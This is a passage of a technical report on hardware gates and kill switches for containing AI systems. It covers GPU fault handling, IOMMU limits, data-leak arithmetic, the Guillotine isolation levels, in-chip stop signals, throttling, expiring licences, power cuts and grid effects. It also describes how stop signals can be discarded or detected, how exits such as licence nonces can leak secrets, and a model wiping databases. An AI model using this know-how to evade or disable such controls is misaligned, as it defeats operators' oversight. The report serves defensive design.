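GPUs also have page tables and a memory unit that blocks forbidden accesses. But an H100 can have about 270,000 threads in progress at once, in groups of 32 called *warps*, and stopping them all at a precise instruction would be difficult. *A Framework for Accelerating Bottlenecks in GPU Execution with Assist Warps* (2016) noted that GPUs still had no interrupt handling apart from some timers for sharing the chip between programs. Nvidia and AMD have since added page faults, but a driver on the host does much of the handling.

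In its manual for the debugger CUDA-GDB, Nvidia warns that a warp may keep executing instructions before the GPU recognises an error. If the warp finishes its work first, the error may never be reported. One of Nvidia's suggestions is to put an endless loop at the end of the program while debugging, so that the warp is still running when the error is reported. In one of the manual's examples, the debugger reports an illegal access at the wrong line and in the wrong block of threads, and the programmer would have to inspect all 512 threads to find the one at fault. Running the suspect lines one step at a time narrows the search to 32 threads but is much slower.

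Intel's *Debug a Page Fault on GPU* explains that a thread on an Intel GPU may also continue while the hardware processes its memory request, because these requests are asynchronous.

The most detailed public account of Nvidia's fault handling comes from Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, who studied the open-source part of Nvidia's driver and triggered faults on purpose. They found two separate paths:

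- **Memory faults.** The GPU's memory unit cannot translate an address, so it writes a record of the address and the kind of access into a buffer and interrupts the host. The record identifies the *channel*, the queue of commands that the request came from. The hardware stalls the group of channels involved, or takes the group off the GPU, until the driver responds.
- **Execution faults.** A processor on the GPU meets an illegal instruction or a similar error and raises a signal. The signal gives the type of error but not the channel. Closed-source software, much of it firmware on the GPU, deals with it.

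If the fault is fatal, the firmware shuts down every channel in the group. This can affect other programs, because Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs share a group. Of the nine kinds of fatal memory fault that Liu and colleagues could trigger, seven ended every program sharing the GPU, as did all five kinds of execution fault. Since version r610, Nvidia's driver can contain execution faults if each program has a fixed share of the GPU's processors. But a server like vLLM handles many users in one program, so even a fault contained to that program can end all their conversations.

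The stall gives a gate a chance to intervene, but it does not stop every instruction immediately. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests on the standard system, an instruction that depended on the forbidden access never took effect, but an independent one did. They also modified the driver to redirect the forbidden access to a dummy page, freeze the offending program and then remove it. The modification took about 1,000 lines of code and contained every memory fault they could trigger. Removing the program completely took between 0.1 and just over 1 second, with the longest times in tests with up to eight faulty programs at once.

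AMD's GPUs handle faults similarly. According to *Shared Virtual Memory* (2024), the GPU's address-translation hardware sends a refusal back to the requesting processor, records the fault in a buffer that filters out duplicates, and then interrupts the driver on the host. The driver handles each fault as it arrives, whereas Nvidia's collects up to 256 in a batch. An illegal address typically ends the running GPU program, according to AMD's *HIP error codes*. The Linux kernel documentation's *GPU Debugging* also lists an option for AMD's driver, vm_fault_stop, that halts the GPU's memory controller after a page fault. This is probably the closest a current GPU comes to failing closed, but it is a debugging aid and would stop every job on the chip.

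A page fault on a GPU is not always a violation, because Nvidia's and AMD's drivers also use faults to move data between host and GPU memory when a program needs it. The driver then supplies the missing page and the program continues. A gate that depended on GPU faults would have to put the protected page in a kind of memory for which the driver does not do this. Otherwise, the driver might open the gate by supplying the page.

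Some transfers cause no fault. *Ember* (2026), a paper on managing GPU memory, describes how a developer can keep data in host memory and add it to the GPU's page table in advance. The GPU then uses host memory directly, without a trap on the CPU or the GPU. The copy engine takes its commands from a queue, and the CPU can trap the request for a copy but not the copy itself. If the program can write to the queue directly, the request doesn't cause a trap either, unless a hypervisor has blocked access to the queue's page.

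The handler's location is also a weakness, because on both makes of GPU the driver that receives memory faults runs on the host, so an intruder who controls the host can change it. Nvidia's driver also writes a numbered message, called an Xid, to the host's log, but the message gives little evidence of intent. Nvidia's *Xid Errors* lists seven possible causes for Xid 13, a common error, from a mistake in the user's program to overheating. For newer GPUs, Nvidia's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* recommends responses such as restarting the program or resetting the GPU, all of which happen after the error has occurred.

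### What the IOMMU adds

The IOMMU restricts device transfers much as the page table restricts memory access by a CPU's instructions. When its tables don't allow a transfer, the IOMMU discards the write or answers the read with an error, then records the fault and interrupts the CPU. The interrupt may arrive some microseconds after the attempt, but the IOMMU has already blocked the transfer.

A gate can leave the holding buffer out of the network card's table, so the card cannot fetch unchecked text. It can also limit the GPU's table to the buffer where tokens are supposed to arrive. Otherwise the GPU could write them somewhere else in host memory, or write directly to the network card's start register.

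The IOMMU checks only the traffic that passes through it, which excludes NVLink traffic. Two cards behind the same PCIe switch may also exchange data directly unless the operator configures the switch to send their traffic through the IOMMU. Some devices can store translations and mark requests as already translated, which the IOMMU may then accept without a full check. For speed, some operators let devices they trust bypass translation. A builder has to turn these shortcuts off or add the devices to the trusted computing base.

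Here too, revoking access to a page takes longer than granting it. The IOMMU caches recent translations, and Linux can postpone clearing old ones to clear many at once. Until it does, a device may still be able to reach a page that the operating system has removed from the table. Because the tables are in ordinary memory, a hypervisor or some other protected component has to control them, not the host's operating system.

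### How much data gets out first

A trap that blocks the forbidden access itself loses no data. The danger is in using a fault as an alarm, where the output flows freely and the system reacts once something looks wrong. If a link carries $B$ bytes a second and the reaction takes $t$ seconds, the amount that gets out is

$$D = B \times t$$

One direction of the PCIe connection on an H100 carries about 64 gigabytes a second. With a reaction time of 10 microseconds,

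$$64\times10^{9} \times 10\times10^{-6} = 640{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

or 640 kB. At four bytes per token that is 160,000 tokens, about as much as a novel and more than most long conversations.

Ten microseconds is a fairly generous assumption for a GPU. *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs* (2025) measured the time to resolve a single page fault on a chip whose CPU and GPU share memory. It took 9 microseconds on average for the CPU and 16 to 18 for the GPU. When the GPU has separate memory, *GPUVM* (2024) found that the host's part in handling a fault can take up to seven times as long as moving the page.

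The table shows how much data three kinds of link could carry before the system reacts. The 18 microseconds are the AMD measurement, and 0.1 seconds is close to the fastest complete removal of a program in the tests by Liu and colleagues. (The last column is an upper limit for their system, because it freezes the program's computation before removing it.)

| Link, in one direction | 10 microseconds | 18 microseconds | 0.1 seconds |
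|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe, 64 GB/s | 640 kB | 1.2 MB | 6.4 GB |
| Network card, 100 GB/s | 1 MB | 1.8 MB | 10 GB |
| NVLink on an H100, 450 GB/s | 4.5 MB | 8.1 MB | 45 GB |

In 0.1 seconds, each link could carry the complete weights of a small model. A faster reaction would help protect weights but not small secrets, because a 32-byte encryption key crosses a 64 GB/s link in half a nanosecond, about two clock cycles of a fast CPU.

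These figures assume that the data already exists and that the sender can fill the link. A model generates new text far more slowly. The server in the earlier examples produces 20,000 tokens a second for all its users, or one every 50 microseconds, so a reaction within 10 microseconds would often come before the next token. The alarm could cut off an answer that the model is still writing, if something could recognise the problem that quickly. A classifier that needs 0.2 seconds cannot, and a PCIe link can carry 12.8 GB in that time.

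### Keep the gate closed and open it on a pass

The gate should therefore stay closed by default and open only for output that has passed the check. A slow reaction then delays an answer instead of releasing a secret. Stale translations also matter less, because if a new permission takes a few microseconds to reach every part of the machine, the output only waits a little longer. The same delay in withdrawing an old permission could let output escape.

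An even better design is for the gate to copy approved bytes to a second buffer that the network card can always read, so the holding buffer never has to be opened. The card's table stays short and fixed, which makes it easier to inspect. If the checker crashes, copying stops, so the gate fails closed even if no one detects the crash.

PCI Express already has a default of this kind. After a reset, a card cannot start DMA transfers until software sets the "bus master enable" bit in its configuration. The port above the card has a similar bit that controls whether it forwards the card's requests towards the host's memory. A gate that controls the port can therefore block these requests without trusting the card. This switch is too coarse to release one answer at a time, but it can keep a machine closed while the gate starts up. Start-up is risky because on many machines the IOMMU does nothing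 until software configures it.

Traps are still useful as a second defence. They stop attempts to bypass the gate and record which program or device tried. But the record can also include ordinary bugs. Liu and colleagues cite a study covering more than 2.1 million hours of H100 use in which memory faults accounted for 94% of the reported errors, and describe these faults as originating in software. Most were presumably ordinary bugs. An attempt to read the holding buffer is more suspicious, because legitimate software has no reason to read it, but a bad address can point there by accident. A single fault is enough reason to keep the gate closed and alert somebody, but it is weak evidence for shutting down a data centre.

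### Hardware that already blocks output

Engineers have built several mechanisms that stop data from leaving a component when a check fails, but all of them are designed to catch malfunctions. None of them would block a model's command to wipe a database if the hardware stored and transmitted that command without error.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | What it blocks | What lifts the block |
|---|---|---|---|
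| Poisoned data | An error in stored or transmitted data that the hardware cannot correct | Use of the damaged bytes | New data written over them |
| Downstream port containment | A serious error at a PCI Express port or below it | The whole link below the port | The driver that controls the port |
| Viral state | A fatal error whose effects may have spread | Data on its way to storage and other devices | Normally a reset |
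| Lockstep cores | Two cores that run the same program and disagree | The controller's outputs | Normally a restart of the controller |

*Poisoning* lets a computer keep running after some memory errors. Server memory stores extra bits that reveal damage and often allow the hardware to repair it. When the hardware can't repair the damage, it marks the bytes as poisoned. The mark travels with the data, and PCI Express has a bit for it in the header of each packet. A CPU core that tries to use the data raises a trap, and the operating system can then end the affected program. Some PCI Express ports can also block poisoned packets. Nvidia has a related system on its data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards. According to Nvidia, error code Xid 94 means that an error affected one program, which has to restart, while Xid 95 means that it affected several and the GPU needs a reset.

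A port that checks each packet for a mark is a simple output gate, but it has the wrong default because it passes every packet without the mark, including data that nobody has checked. A chip designer could instead add an "approved" mark that only the checker can set and have the port drop every packet without it. Using the existing poison mark to hold output would be clumsy, since any program that touched the marked buffer by mistake might crash.

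*Downstream port containment* works on a whole link. According to Busch, who wrote the Linux driver for it, the hardware disables the link below the port when containment begins. The driver then removes the devices on the far side from the system before clearing the port's error status so that the link can restart. An early version of the source code, *pcie dpc*, lists the triggers as uncorrectable errors that the port detects itself and fatal and non-fatal error messages that it receives from devices.

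This could be the easiest of the four to reuse, because the PCI Express specification also allows ports to offer a software trigger. Where a port has one, a gate can disconnect a GPU or network card from the host by setting a single bit. But the driver can bring the link back, so the gate has to control the port and prevent the host's operating system from accessing it. A network card also stays connected to the network, and if it has its own processors and memory, it can still send whatever it fetched before the link went down. The gate should therefore disconnect the network cable or the switch port at the other end as well.

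Intel's servers have a more drastic mechanism for errors that might already have affected other data. One processor enters the *viral* state and adds a flag to its messages to the other processors, which then enter it too. The parts of the processors that connect to devices then block outgoing data, so that corrupted results do not reach a disk or the network. CXL, a standard for connecting memory and accelerators to CPUs, has a version that the machine's designer can enable. The CXL specification requires a device with permanent storage, or with an outside connection that might lead to storage, to isolate itself without waiting for help from the host. The device must still respond to the host's requests, because the host may freeze if it gets no response.

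Both rules would suit a gate. A flag that travels with ordinary messages can reach every processor in a machine without extra wiring. A device that blocks outgoing data but still responds to the host leaves the system in a state investigators can examine. Processor makers would probably have to provide a safe way to raise the flag on purpose. The machine normally needs a reset afterwards, so the mechanism would work better as an emergency stop than as a check on each answer.

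*Lockstep* microcontrollers operate safety equipment such as brakes and power steering in cars. Two cores run the same program, with the second usually a few clock cycles behind so that one electrical disturbance does not affect both in the same way. A circuit continuously compares their signals. If the signals differ, the chip raises an error signal and can switch its output pins to a preset safe setting. A separate chip often monitors the error signal and cuts power to the motor if an error occurs. Ordinary data-centre processors rarely have this protection, which is one reason their wrong results can go unnoticed.

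The comparison catches a hardware fault in either core but not a mistake in the program, because both cores then produce the same wrong result at the same point. Running a content classifier in lockstep would therefore not make it more accurate, and both copies would approve the same disguised message.

Lockstep chips are better suited to the small component that acts on the verdict. One automotive supplier already sells microcontrollers with two matched cores, tested error circuits and outputs that switch off when the cores disagree. Such a chip could verify each approval and enable the sender. At 400 approvals a second, it would have 2.5 milliseconds for each. That may be tight for a public-key signature without dedicated circuits, but it is ample for a simpler code based on a shared secret key. The microcontroller is far too slow to carry the traffic, so a faster component has to move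 the data. If the microcontroller's pin opened the whole link for even a millisecond, a fast card could send megabytes of unchecked data. The pin should instead enable a sender that can read only the buffer of approved bytes.

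## Switching the system off: stop signals, expiring permissions and power cuts

If an intruder bypasses the output gate, the operator has to stop the computation or disconnect the machine. The methods for doing this differ mainly in speed and in whether the machine stops or keeps running when a message is lost.

### Guillotine's six levels of isolation

Few emergencies call for the most drastic response first. For their Guillotine sandbox, Mickens and colleagues define six levels of isolation:

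| Level | State of the model | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | It can use every port the hypervisor has granted it | Nothing to undo |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, keeps more detailed logs, or both | Change a setting |
| Severed | It has no ports, but its cores stay on | Change a setting |
| Offline | All cores are without power, and the network and power cables are unplugged | Reconnect the cables and restart |
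| Decapitation | As for offline, but the cables are damaged | Replace the cables by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse has destroyed the cores, cables and cooling | Rebuild |

The severed level is the most useful for investigators because the hypervisor cores can still read the model's memory and feed it simulated replies from devices to find out what it would do next. Going offline ends this, because ordinary memory loses its contents without power. Damaging the cables guards against an intruder who has taken over the machinery that plugs them in, since that machinery cannot repair a cut cable. Destroying the hardware goes further, but it destroys the evidence, could injure staff, and has no effect on copies of the model elsewhere.

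A control console, a separate machine with its own wiring to the hypervisor cores, carries out each change of isolation level. The hypervisor's software can move the model to a stricter level by itself but never to a looser one. Seven administrators can also change the level by voting through a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds cryptographic keys. Tightening the isolation takes three votes, and loosening it takes five.

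To prevent a stop, an attacker would therefore have to corrupt or silence five of the seven administrators, because any three who remain can still order it. Releasing a stopped model also takes five administrators. The lower threshold for stopping also helps when administrators are hard to reach. If each one independently has an 80% chance of answering an urgent call within ten minutes, there is a 99.5% chance that at least three will answer in that time, but only an 85% chance that at least five will.

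Mickens and colleagues set no higher voting threshold for destroying equipment. Read literally, their rule lets three administrators who are fooled by a convincing forgery flood a data centre, and no later vote could reverse the damage. A builder would probably want to require more votes for the two levels that damage equipment.

Michael Vermeer of RAND told USA Today that anyone using a kill switch probably wants to use it quickly and to know "pretty well" that it is necessary. Collecting three votes makes a mistaken stop less likely but could take minutes, so Guillotine also has an automatic trigger. The console and the hypervisor cores regularly exchange a short message called a *heartbeat*. If either side stops receiving it, the system goes offline.

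This makes the heartbeat a *dead-man's switch*, a mechanism that stops the system unless permission keeps arriving. Disconnecting the console's cable therefore triggers a stop, whether an intruder cuts it to block a stop command or a technician unplugs it by mistake. Mickens and colleagues do not specify how often the heartbeat should come. If it came once a second and the system tolerated two missed beats, the stop would begin after about three seconds. In that time, the server in the earlier examples could generate 60,000 tokens.

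If the heartbeat stops, the model goes straight to offline, skipping severed. This loses the contents of its memory, which makes an investigation harder, but using severed would be worse. Severed relies on the hypervisor cores to keep the ports closed, and a core that has lost contact may be the part that has failed.

### A stop signal that the chip checks itself

Guillotine's console needs dedicated wires that ordinary AI servers do not have. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a senior thesis at Princeton University, describes a small circuit inside the GPU that accepts a stop signal through the GPU's normal memory traffic. It works roughly like this:

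1. A trusted monitor outside the GPU decides that the system should stop and prepares a 64-byte encrypted message.
2. The message enters the GPU as data and passes along the wires that carry writes from the caches to memory.
3. The circuit watches those wires. Neither the operating system nor the model can detect it there.
4. The circuit uses a secret key stored on the chip to check that the message is genuine, and a counter to check that it is new.
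5. If both checks succeed, the circuit disables the GPU's computing units or slows them down.

The encryption method, ChaCha20-Poly1305, is a widely used standard that also reveals any change to the message. The counter is there because an intruder could record a genuine message and send it again. Replays would be especially harmful here because the trigger works as a toggle. If each valid message simply reverses the current state, a replayed stop message would turn the GPU back on. (For the same reason, an anxious operator who sends a second, newly numbered stop message to be safe might restart the machine. Separate "stop" and "resume" messages would avoid this.)

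Forzani wrote the design in a circuit description language, which engineers can simulate and later turn into a chip, and added it to two small GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In testing, the circuit accepted genuine messages and rejected replays. Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly one microsecond at the 1.41 gigahertz of Nvidia's A100. The cryptographic part would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. The small delay and area are encouraging, but a modern data-centre GPU is far more complicated than either test design, and nobody has yet manufactured the circuit.

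Delivering the stop message is harder than checking it, because the message normally has to pass through the host, and an intruder who controls the host can discard anything that looks like a stop signal. Forzani therefore tried hiding the message in ordinary English sentences. A language model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, and these numbers carry the hidden bytes. Recovering the bytes requires running a complete model on the GPU.

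Forzani found two ways to detect the disguise. The sentences were statistically unusual enough for software to spot, and the program that decodes them uses the GPU in a recognisably different way from a normal model. An intruder who knew about the scheme could look for either sign. On a site that the operator controls, a separate wire to each machine would be simpler and more dependable.

A stop signal fails open, because a machine that never receives it keeps running. The signal also has to reach every machine running the system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but that powerful AI systems run on many at once and have no single plug.

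### Slowing the chip down instead

Forzani's circuit can slow a GPU as well as disable it. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), another Princeton senior thesis, examines how to slow a GPU through its *shared memory*, a small, fast memory next to each group of processors. Shared memory consists of banks that the processors can use at the same time. Malek designed a circuit that reduces the number of available banks while a program is running, so the processors have to wait for data.

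*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani, Malek and Wentzlaff, 2026) compares this with other ways of restricting a GPU's memory. The paper focuses on memory partly because selectively cutting the arithmetic units would require more invasive changes to the chip.

Serving a language model has two phases that use memory differently. While processing a prompt, the GPU handles many tokens together and reuses the same data, so it benefits from a large cache. While generating an answer, it produces one token at a time for each conversation and spends much of its time waiting for memory. The table shows how much performance each phase lost when Ma and Forzani simulated cutting a resource to an eighth of its normal level or making a delay eight times as long.

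| Restriction | Loss when processing prompts | Loss when generating answers |
|---|---|---|
| Less space in the main cache | 80% | 3% |
| A longer delay for each use of the main cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer replies from the main cache per second | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer shared-memory banks | 63% | 17% |

No single restriction works well in both phases, so a controller would have to combine at least two or know which phase is under way. Two independent restrictions that each halve performance should together leave a quarter of it, but most of the pairs that Ma and Forzani tested had less effect than that, because restricting a second resource makes less difference once the first is limiting performance.

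The extra circuits are small, with about 10,000 one-bit storage cells or fewer for each restriction. Performance settles at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. Ma and Forzani give the longest of these times as about 50 milliseconds on an A100, but at the clock speed they state, 80,000 cycles take only 57 microseconds.

After an 80% loss, a model that normally writes 50 tokens a second in a conversation would still write 10, so the 60-token command from the earlier example would take 6 seconds instead of 1.2. That gives an automatic check more time, but if nothing stops the command, it still gets out. Throttling works better against harm that needs a lot of computation, such as searching thousands of programs for security flaws. Ma and Forzani point out that a throttled system could keep up its speed by switching to a smaller model, which they count as a success because the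 smaller model is less capable.

They also claim that the restrictions slow AI work much more than other work. To test this, they simulated six programs that do not use language models, from fields such as graphics and scientific computing. The three cache restrictions slowed these programs far less than the AI workload. Restricting shared memory did too, except for FDTD3d, a scientific calculation that also relies on shared memory. Switching off some of the GPU's processors slowed nearly everything.

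The tests covered only six programs, all from Nvidia's collection of demonstration code. The hardware responds to how a program uses memory, whatever the program's purpose. A physics simulation that multiplies large matrices would probably be affected about as much as a language model, because prompt processing consists mostly of the same operation. Ma and Forzani ran the tests on a simulated A100, a GPU Nvidia introduced in 2020, but they expect the pattern to hold on newer chips.

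The ability to slow one program without slowing others is also of limited use on the many data-centre GPUs that run only a language model. Slowing the model slows every customer's conversation on that chip, including the harmless ones. Selective slowing helps most on a machine that shares its GPU between AI and other work.

### Permission that runs out

None of these signals can reach a chip in an unknown location, behind shielding and without an internet connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a dead-man's switch inside the chip. The manufacturer would spread thousands of small *security blocks* across each accelerator, and each block would perform some simple task that the rest of the chip needs. One block might route data, for example, sending it left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Each block works independently:

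1. When the chip powers on, the block's *usage allowance* is zero, so it does not perform its task.
2. The block generates a *nonce*, a random 128-bit number to be used only once. The chip sends it to an authority, probably through the owner.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for this nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit.
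5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each time the block performs its task, the allowance falls by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops.

The nonce prevents an owner from using an old licence again. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, all receiving two licences a day for five years. The chance that a new nonce matches any of the roughly $3.7\times10^{12}$ already used is then about $10^{-26}$. (Petrie's paper gives both figures ten times too high, which does not affect the argument.)

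A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80\times10^{9}} = 0.5\%$$

of the chip's total. Having so many blocks makes the switch harder to disable by physical tampering. It also means more parts that can fail and stop a legitimate owner's chip. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's lifetime, about 1% of chips would lose a block, and a single faulty block could be enough to spoil the results. Petrie expects manufacturers to control this risk as they do for a chip's other components, but the proposal is only a paper design, with no circuit to test.

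When the authority refuses a new licence, the chip continues until it has used up its remaining allowance. If the allowance is $A$ operations and the block performs $r$ operations a second, the stop takes

$$t = \frac{A}{r}$$

seconds. Petrie recommends licences that last long enough to survive a network failure, perhaps for days. In three days, a server that produces 20,000 tokens a second could generate more than five billion tokens. The allowance counts operations and not hours, so an intruder who ran the chip at a tenth of its speed would have 30 days.

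Shorter licences would stop the chip sooner but would need a more reliable connection and many more signatures. Petrie's example of a billion blocks with two licences a day requires about 23,000 signatures a second. One-minute licences would require nearly 17 million a second, and a two-minute network failure would then stop every chip that depended on the connection. If the authority lost all copies of its signing keys, the chips would stop permanently.

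This makes Petrie's switch a poor emergency stop but a good defence against theft. Thieves normally have to unplug a chip to move it, which resets the allowance to zero, so they cannot use the time left on the old licence. The days of delay matter mainly for chips that stay plugged in, such as those of an owner in a dispute with the authority.

The reset could also make the switch faster in an emergency. If the operator refuses new licences and briefly interrupts the power, the chips cannot resume work when the power returns. However, the whole site would also need new licences to restart after every accidental power failure.

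Renewals create another exit that an output gate has to cover. Petrie estimates that each renewal sends about 10 kilobytes of nonces out of the chip and acknowledges that this may worry operators of isolated data centres. With 10,000 blocks, the nonces alone would come to 160 kilobytes. Even 10 kilobytes could hold a 32-byte secret key hundreds of times over. The gate could not detect the theft by inspecting the data, because an encrypted secret looks the same as a random number.

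### Pulling the plug

Cutting the power needs no new chips. Vermeer told USA Today that a kill switch for a building or data centre could be "trivially easy", and gave pulling a plug and blocking internet access as examples. Pulling a plug is simple, but disconnecting a data centre from the grid is not enough to shut it down, because engineers design data centres to keep running when the grid fails.

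The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grids, describes the usual backup power arrangements in its *Incident Review*. An *uninterruptible power supply* (UPS) takes over instantly when the grid voltage drops. Some sites have central units of 2 to 5 megawatts with batteries that last long enough for a generator to start. Others have a small battery unit of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack, or a heavy flywheel that supplies power while a diesel engine starts.

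If an operator disconnects such a site from the grid, the model may keep running without interruption. To stop it, the operator has to cut the power between the backup supply and the computers. For a load of 100 megawatts, that could mean disconnecting the output of 20 to 50 central UPS units, or of at least 25,000 units if the batteries are in the racks. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button that also disconnects the central UPS, partly to protect firefighters from live equipment, but someone has to check that it covers any batteries in the racks too.

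A builder can make the machines shut off when the control wiring fails by powering them through a *contactor*, an electrically operated switch that stays closed only while current flows through its coil. If the control wire breaks, the contactor opens and the machines lose power. Giving each group of racks its own contactor would let the operator stop one group without stopping the whole building.

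Cutting the network is easier to reverse than cutting the power, and it leaves the machines on for investigators to examine. But the model can still delete files or damage equipment inside the building. The operator also has to disconnect the back-end network and the management controllers, as well as the main internet connection.

### What a sudden stop destroys

A power cut stops all work on the affected machines, and some of that work is easier to recover than the rest. If a server is writing 400 chatbot answers when its power is cut, the 400 users are inconvenienced but can ask again.

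When the switch stops a training run, the company loses all progress since the last checkpoint. Suppose a run uses 10,000 accelerators, each costing $2 an hour, and saves a checkpoint every hour. A stop at a random moment wastes half an hour of work on average, or about $10,000, plus the time needed to restart. This is small compared with the cost of a large training run, and more frequent checkpoints would reduce the loss from each stop.

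Agents are a harder case, because a stopped agent may leave a job half done. It might have moved half of a company's customer records to a new database and deleted them from the old one, or paid an invoice without recording the payment. Because of the output commit problem, restoring the agent from a checkpoint does not undo these actions. If the output gate kept a log of every tool call on a separate machine, people could at least see where the agent stopped.

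Operators could measure these costs in their own systems by stopping a small group of machines on purpose and recording how long recovery takes.

### When hundreds of megawatts disappear

A power grid has to balance supply and demand from moment to moment, and a large data centre can use as much electricity as a city. If the data centre suddenly stops drawing power, power stations briefly produce too much, which raises the frequency of the alternating current and the voltage near the site.

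Large groups of data centres have disconnected from the grid by accident, though nobody has published a test of this with an AI kill switch. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed in the eastern United States. The line's automatic controls repeatedly tried to reconnect it, causing six short voltage drops in 82 seconds. According to NERC, data centres in the area switched to backup power, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid.

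Many of the data centres had controls that counted voltage drops and moved the site to backup power after three in one minute. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third drop and did not return for hours, because staff had to reconnect these sites by hand. The utilities' equipment had not disconnected any of the data centres.

The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators had to switch off equipment that normally supports it. NERC concluded that neither change threatened the grid's reliability. But it warned that the risk would grow as more data centres connected, and that too many sites returning at once could cause new problems.

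A bigger loss followed on 22 July 2026 in Northern Virginia, again after a fault on a single line. The grid operator, PJM, reports that 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid first, and the resulting voltage disturbance caused another 1,099 megawatts to leave. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest of its kind it has experienced. This is less than the sum of the two waves, and PJM does not explain the difference. Its operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 minutes the standard allows.

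In both events, the computers kept running on backup power, but a deliberate shutdown of the same size would affect the grid in much the same way. Stopping one 300-megawatt site would remove a fifth as much load as the grid lost in 2024 without serious trouble. Stopping every data centre in Northern Virginia at once would be much riskier and, judging by the second wave in 2026, could also push neighbouring sites off the grid. A small or isolated grid would have less room for error in either case.

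Sites with similar equipment are more likely to disconnect at the same time. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that companies copied the same designs and settings from site to site, so many sites now disconnect together. If a company used identical kill switch settings everywhere, a false alarm that reached every site could shut them all down at once.

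Between the 2024 and 2026 losses, NERC asked the industry to prepare. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) notes that some of these losses happen within seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses". An alert that NERC issued on 4 May 2026, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions for grid companies. Several bear directly on kill switches:

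- Grid planners should collect each site's maximum rates for reducing and increasing its load, and the timing of its reconnection.
- They should study how the sudden loss of data centres would affect the grid, including losses that the customers themselves cause.
- Grid operators should set up direct communication with data centres for planned work and emergencies.

Companies had to report their progress to NERC by 3 August, but the actions themselves are not mandatory. On 16 July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for these loads by the end of 2026. PJM expects that in 2027 further rules will require them to stay connected during voltage and frequency disturbances. Those rules are meant to prevent unnecessary disconnections, so a data centre with a kill switch should agree with its grid operator beforehand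 on how a deliberate disconnection would work.

### Stopping the output before the power

An operator can often avoid a sudden loss of load by stopping the model's output first and reducing the power afterwards. A possible sequence for a 300-megawatt site is:

1. The output gate closes and the operator disconnects the outside network.
2. The operator pauses the suspect model and copies its memory for investigators.
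3. The operator tells the grid company that a shutdown has begun.
4. The site reduces its load by, say, 30 megawatts a minute, so the shutdown takes ten minutes.
5. After the investigation, the site restarts in stages at a rate agreed with the grid company.

Pausing a model or cutting off its users also reduces the site's electricity use, because idle chips need less power. To keep the reduction gradual, the operator could pause only the affected machines at first, or have the others run harmless calculations for a few minutes.

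The sequence works only if the gate and the network cut have closed every exit. A single network card still connected at 100 gigabytes a second could send 60 terabytes during a ten-minute shutdown. If any exit may still be open, the operator should cut power to the suspect racks immediately. A modern AI rack uses on the order of 100 kilowatts, so cutting power to 100 racks would remove only about 10 megawatts of load from the grid, less than 1% of the loss in July 2024.

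## Protecting the gate against tampering

A gate or kill switch can fail because someone has rewritten its firmware, copied its keys or cut a wire, and the operator may not find out until they need it. Every protection costs money or makes repairs harder, so a builder should first work out who might tamper with the gate and what they could reach.

### Five kinds of attacker

| Attacker | What the attacker can reach | Must a data-centre operator's gate resist it? |
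|---|---|---|
| The model | Anything its harness will run, and flaws in the software around it | Yes |
| A remote intruder | The host's operating system, perhaps the management network | Yes |
| An insider with credentials | Settings, updates and signing keys, sometimes the machine room | Yes |
| A compromised supplier | The design, parts or firmware, before delivery | As far as possible, though nobody can rule it out |
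| An owner who wants the gate gone | The chip itself, for months, in a laboratory | Only if the chips may end up in hostile hands |

An operator that installs a gate for its own protection wants it to work, so the gate needs defending against its owner only when it serves somebody else, such as a regulator, a treaty partner or the country that exported the chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that chip security has mostly protected users, but here the users may be the attackers. They distinguish three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very keen to avoid discovery. In a covert one, they spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery. In an open one, they spend heavily and don't care who finds out.

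The number of people involved differs too. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats on domestic rules to involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone involved might reveal the cheating. Dozens took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, one of the larger known cases. A state that secretly breaks a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists, and one that breaks it openly could assign thousands.

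The number of devices an attacker must defeat matters as much as the attacker's budget. Someone who wants a model's weights may need to break into only one machine, while someone who wants to use locked chips at scale has to unlock thousands. Petrie designs his off-switch mainly against a secret project with a billion dollars and tries to stop it from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. If the project spent its whole budget unlocking exactly 10,000, it would pay $100,000 per chip, over three times the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100. A licence lock can therefore succeed just by being expensive to defeat. Expense does much less to protect a gate that guards weights or passwords, because the attacker may need to open it only once.

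### Signed firmware

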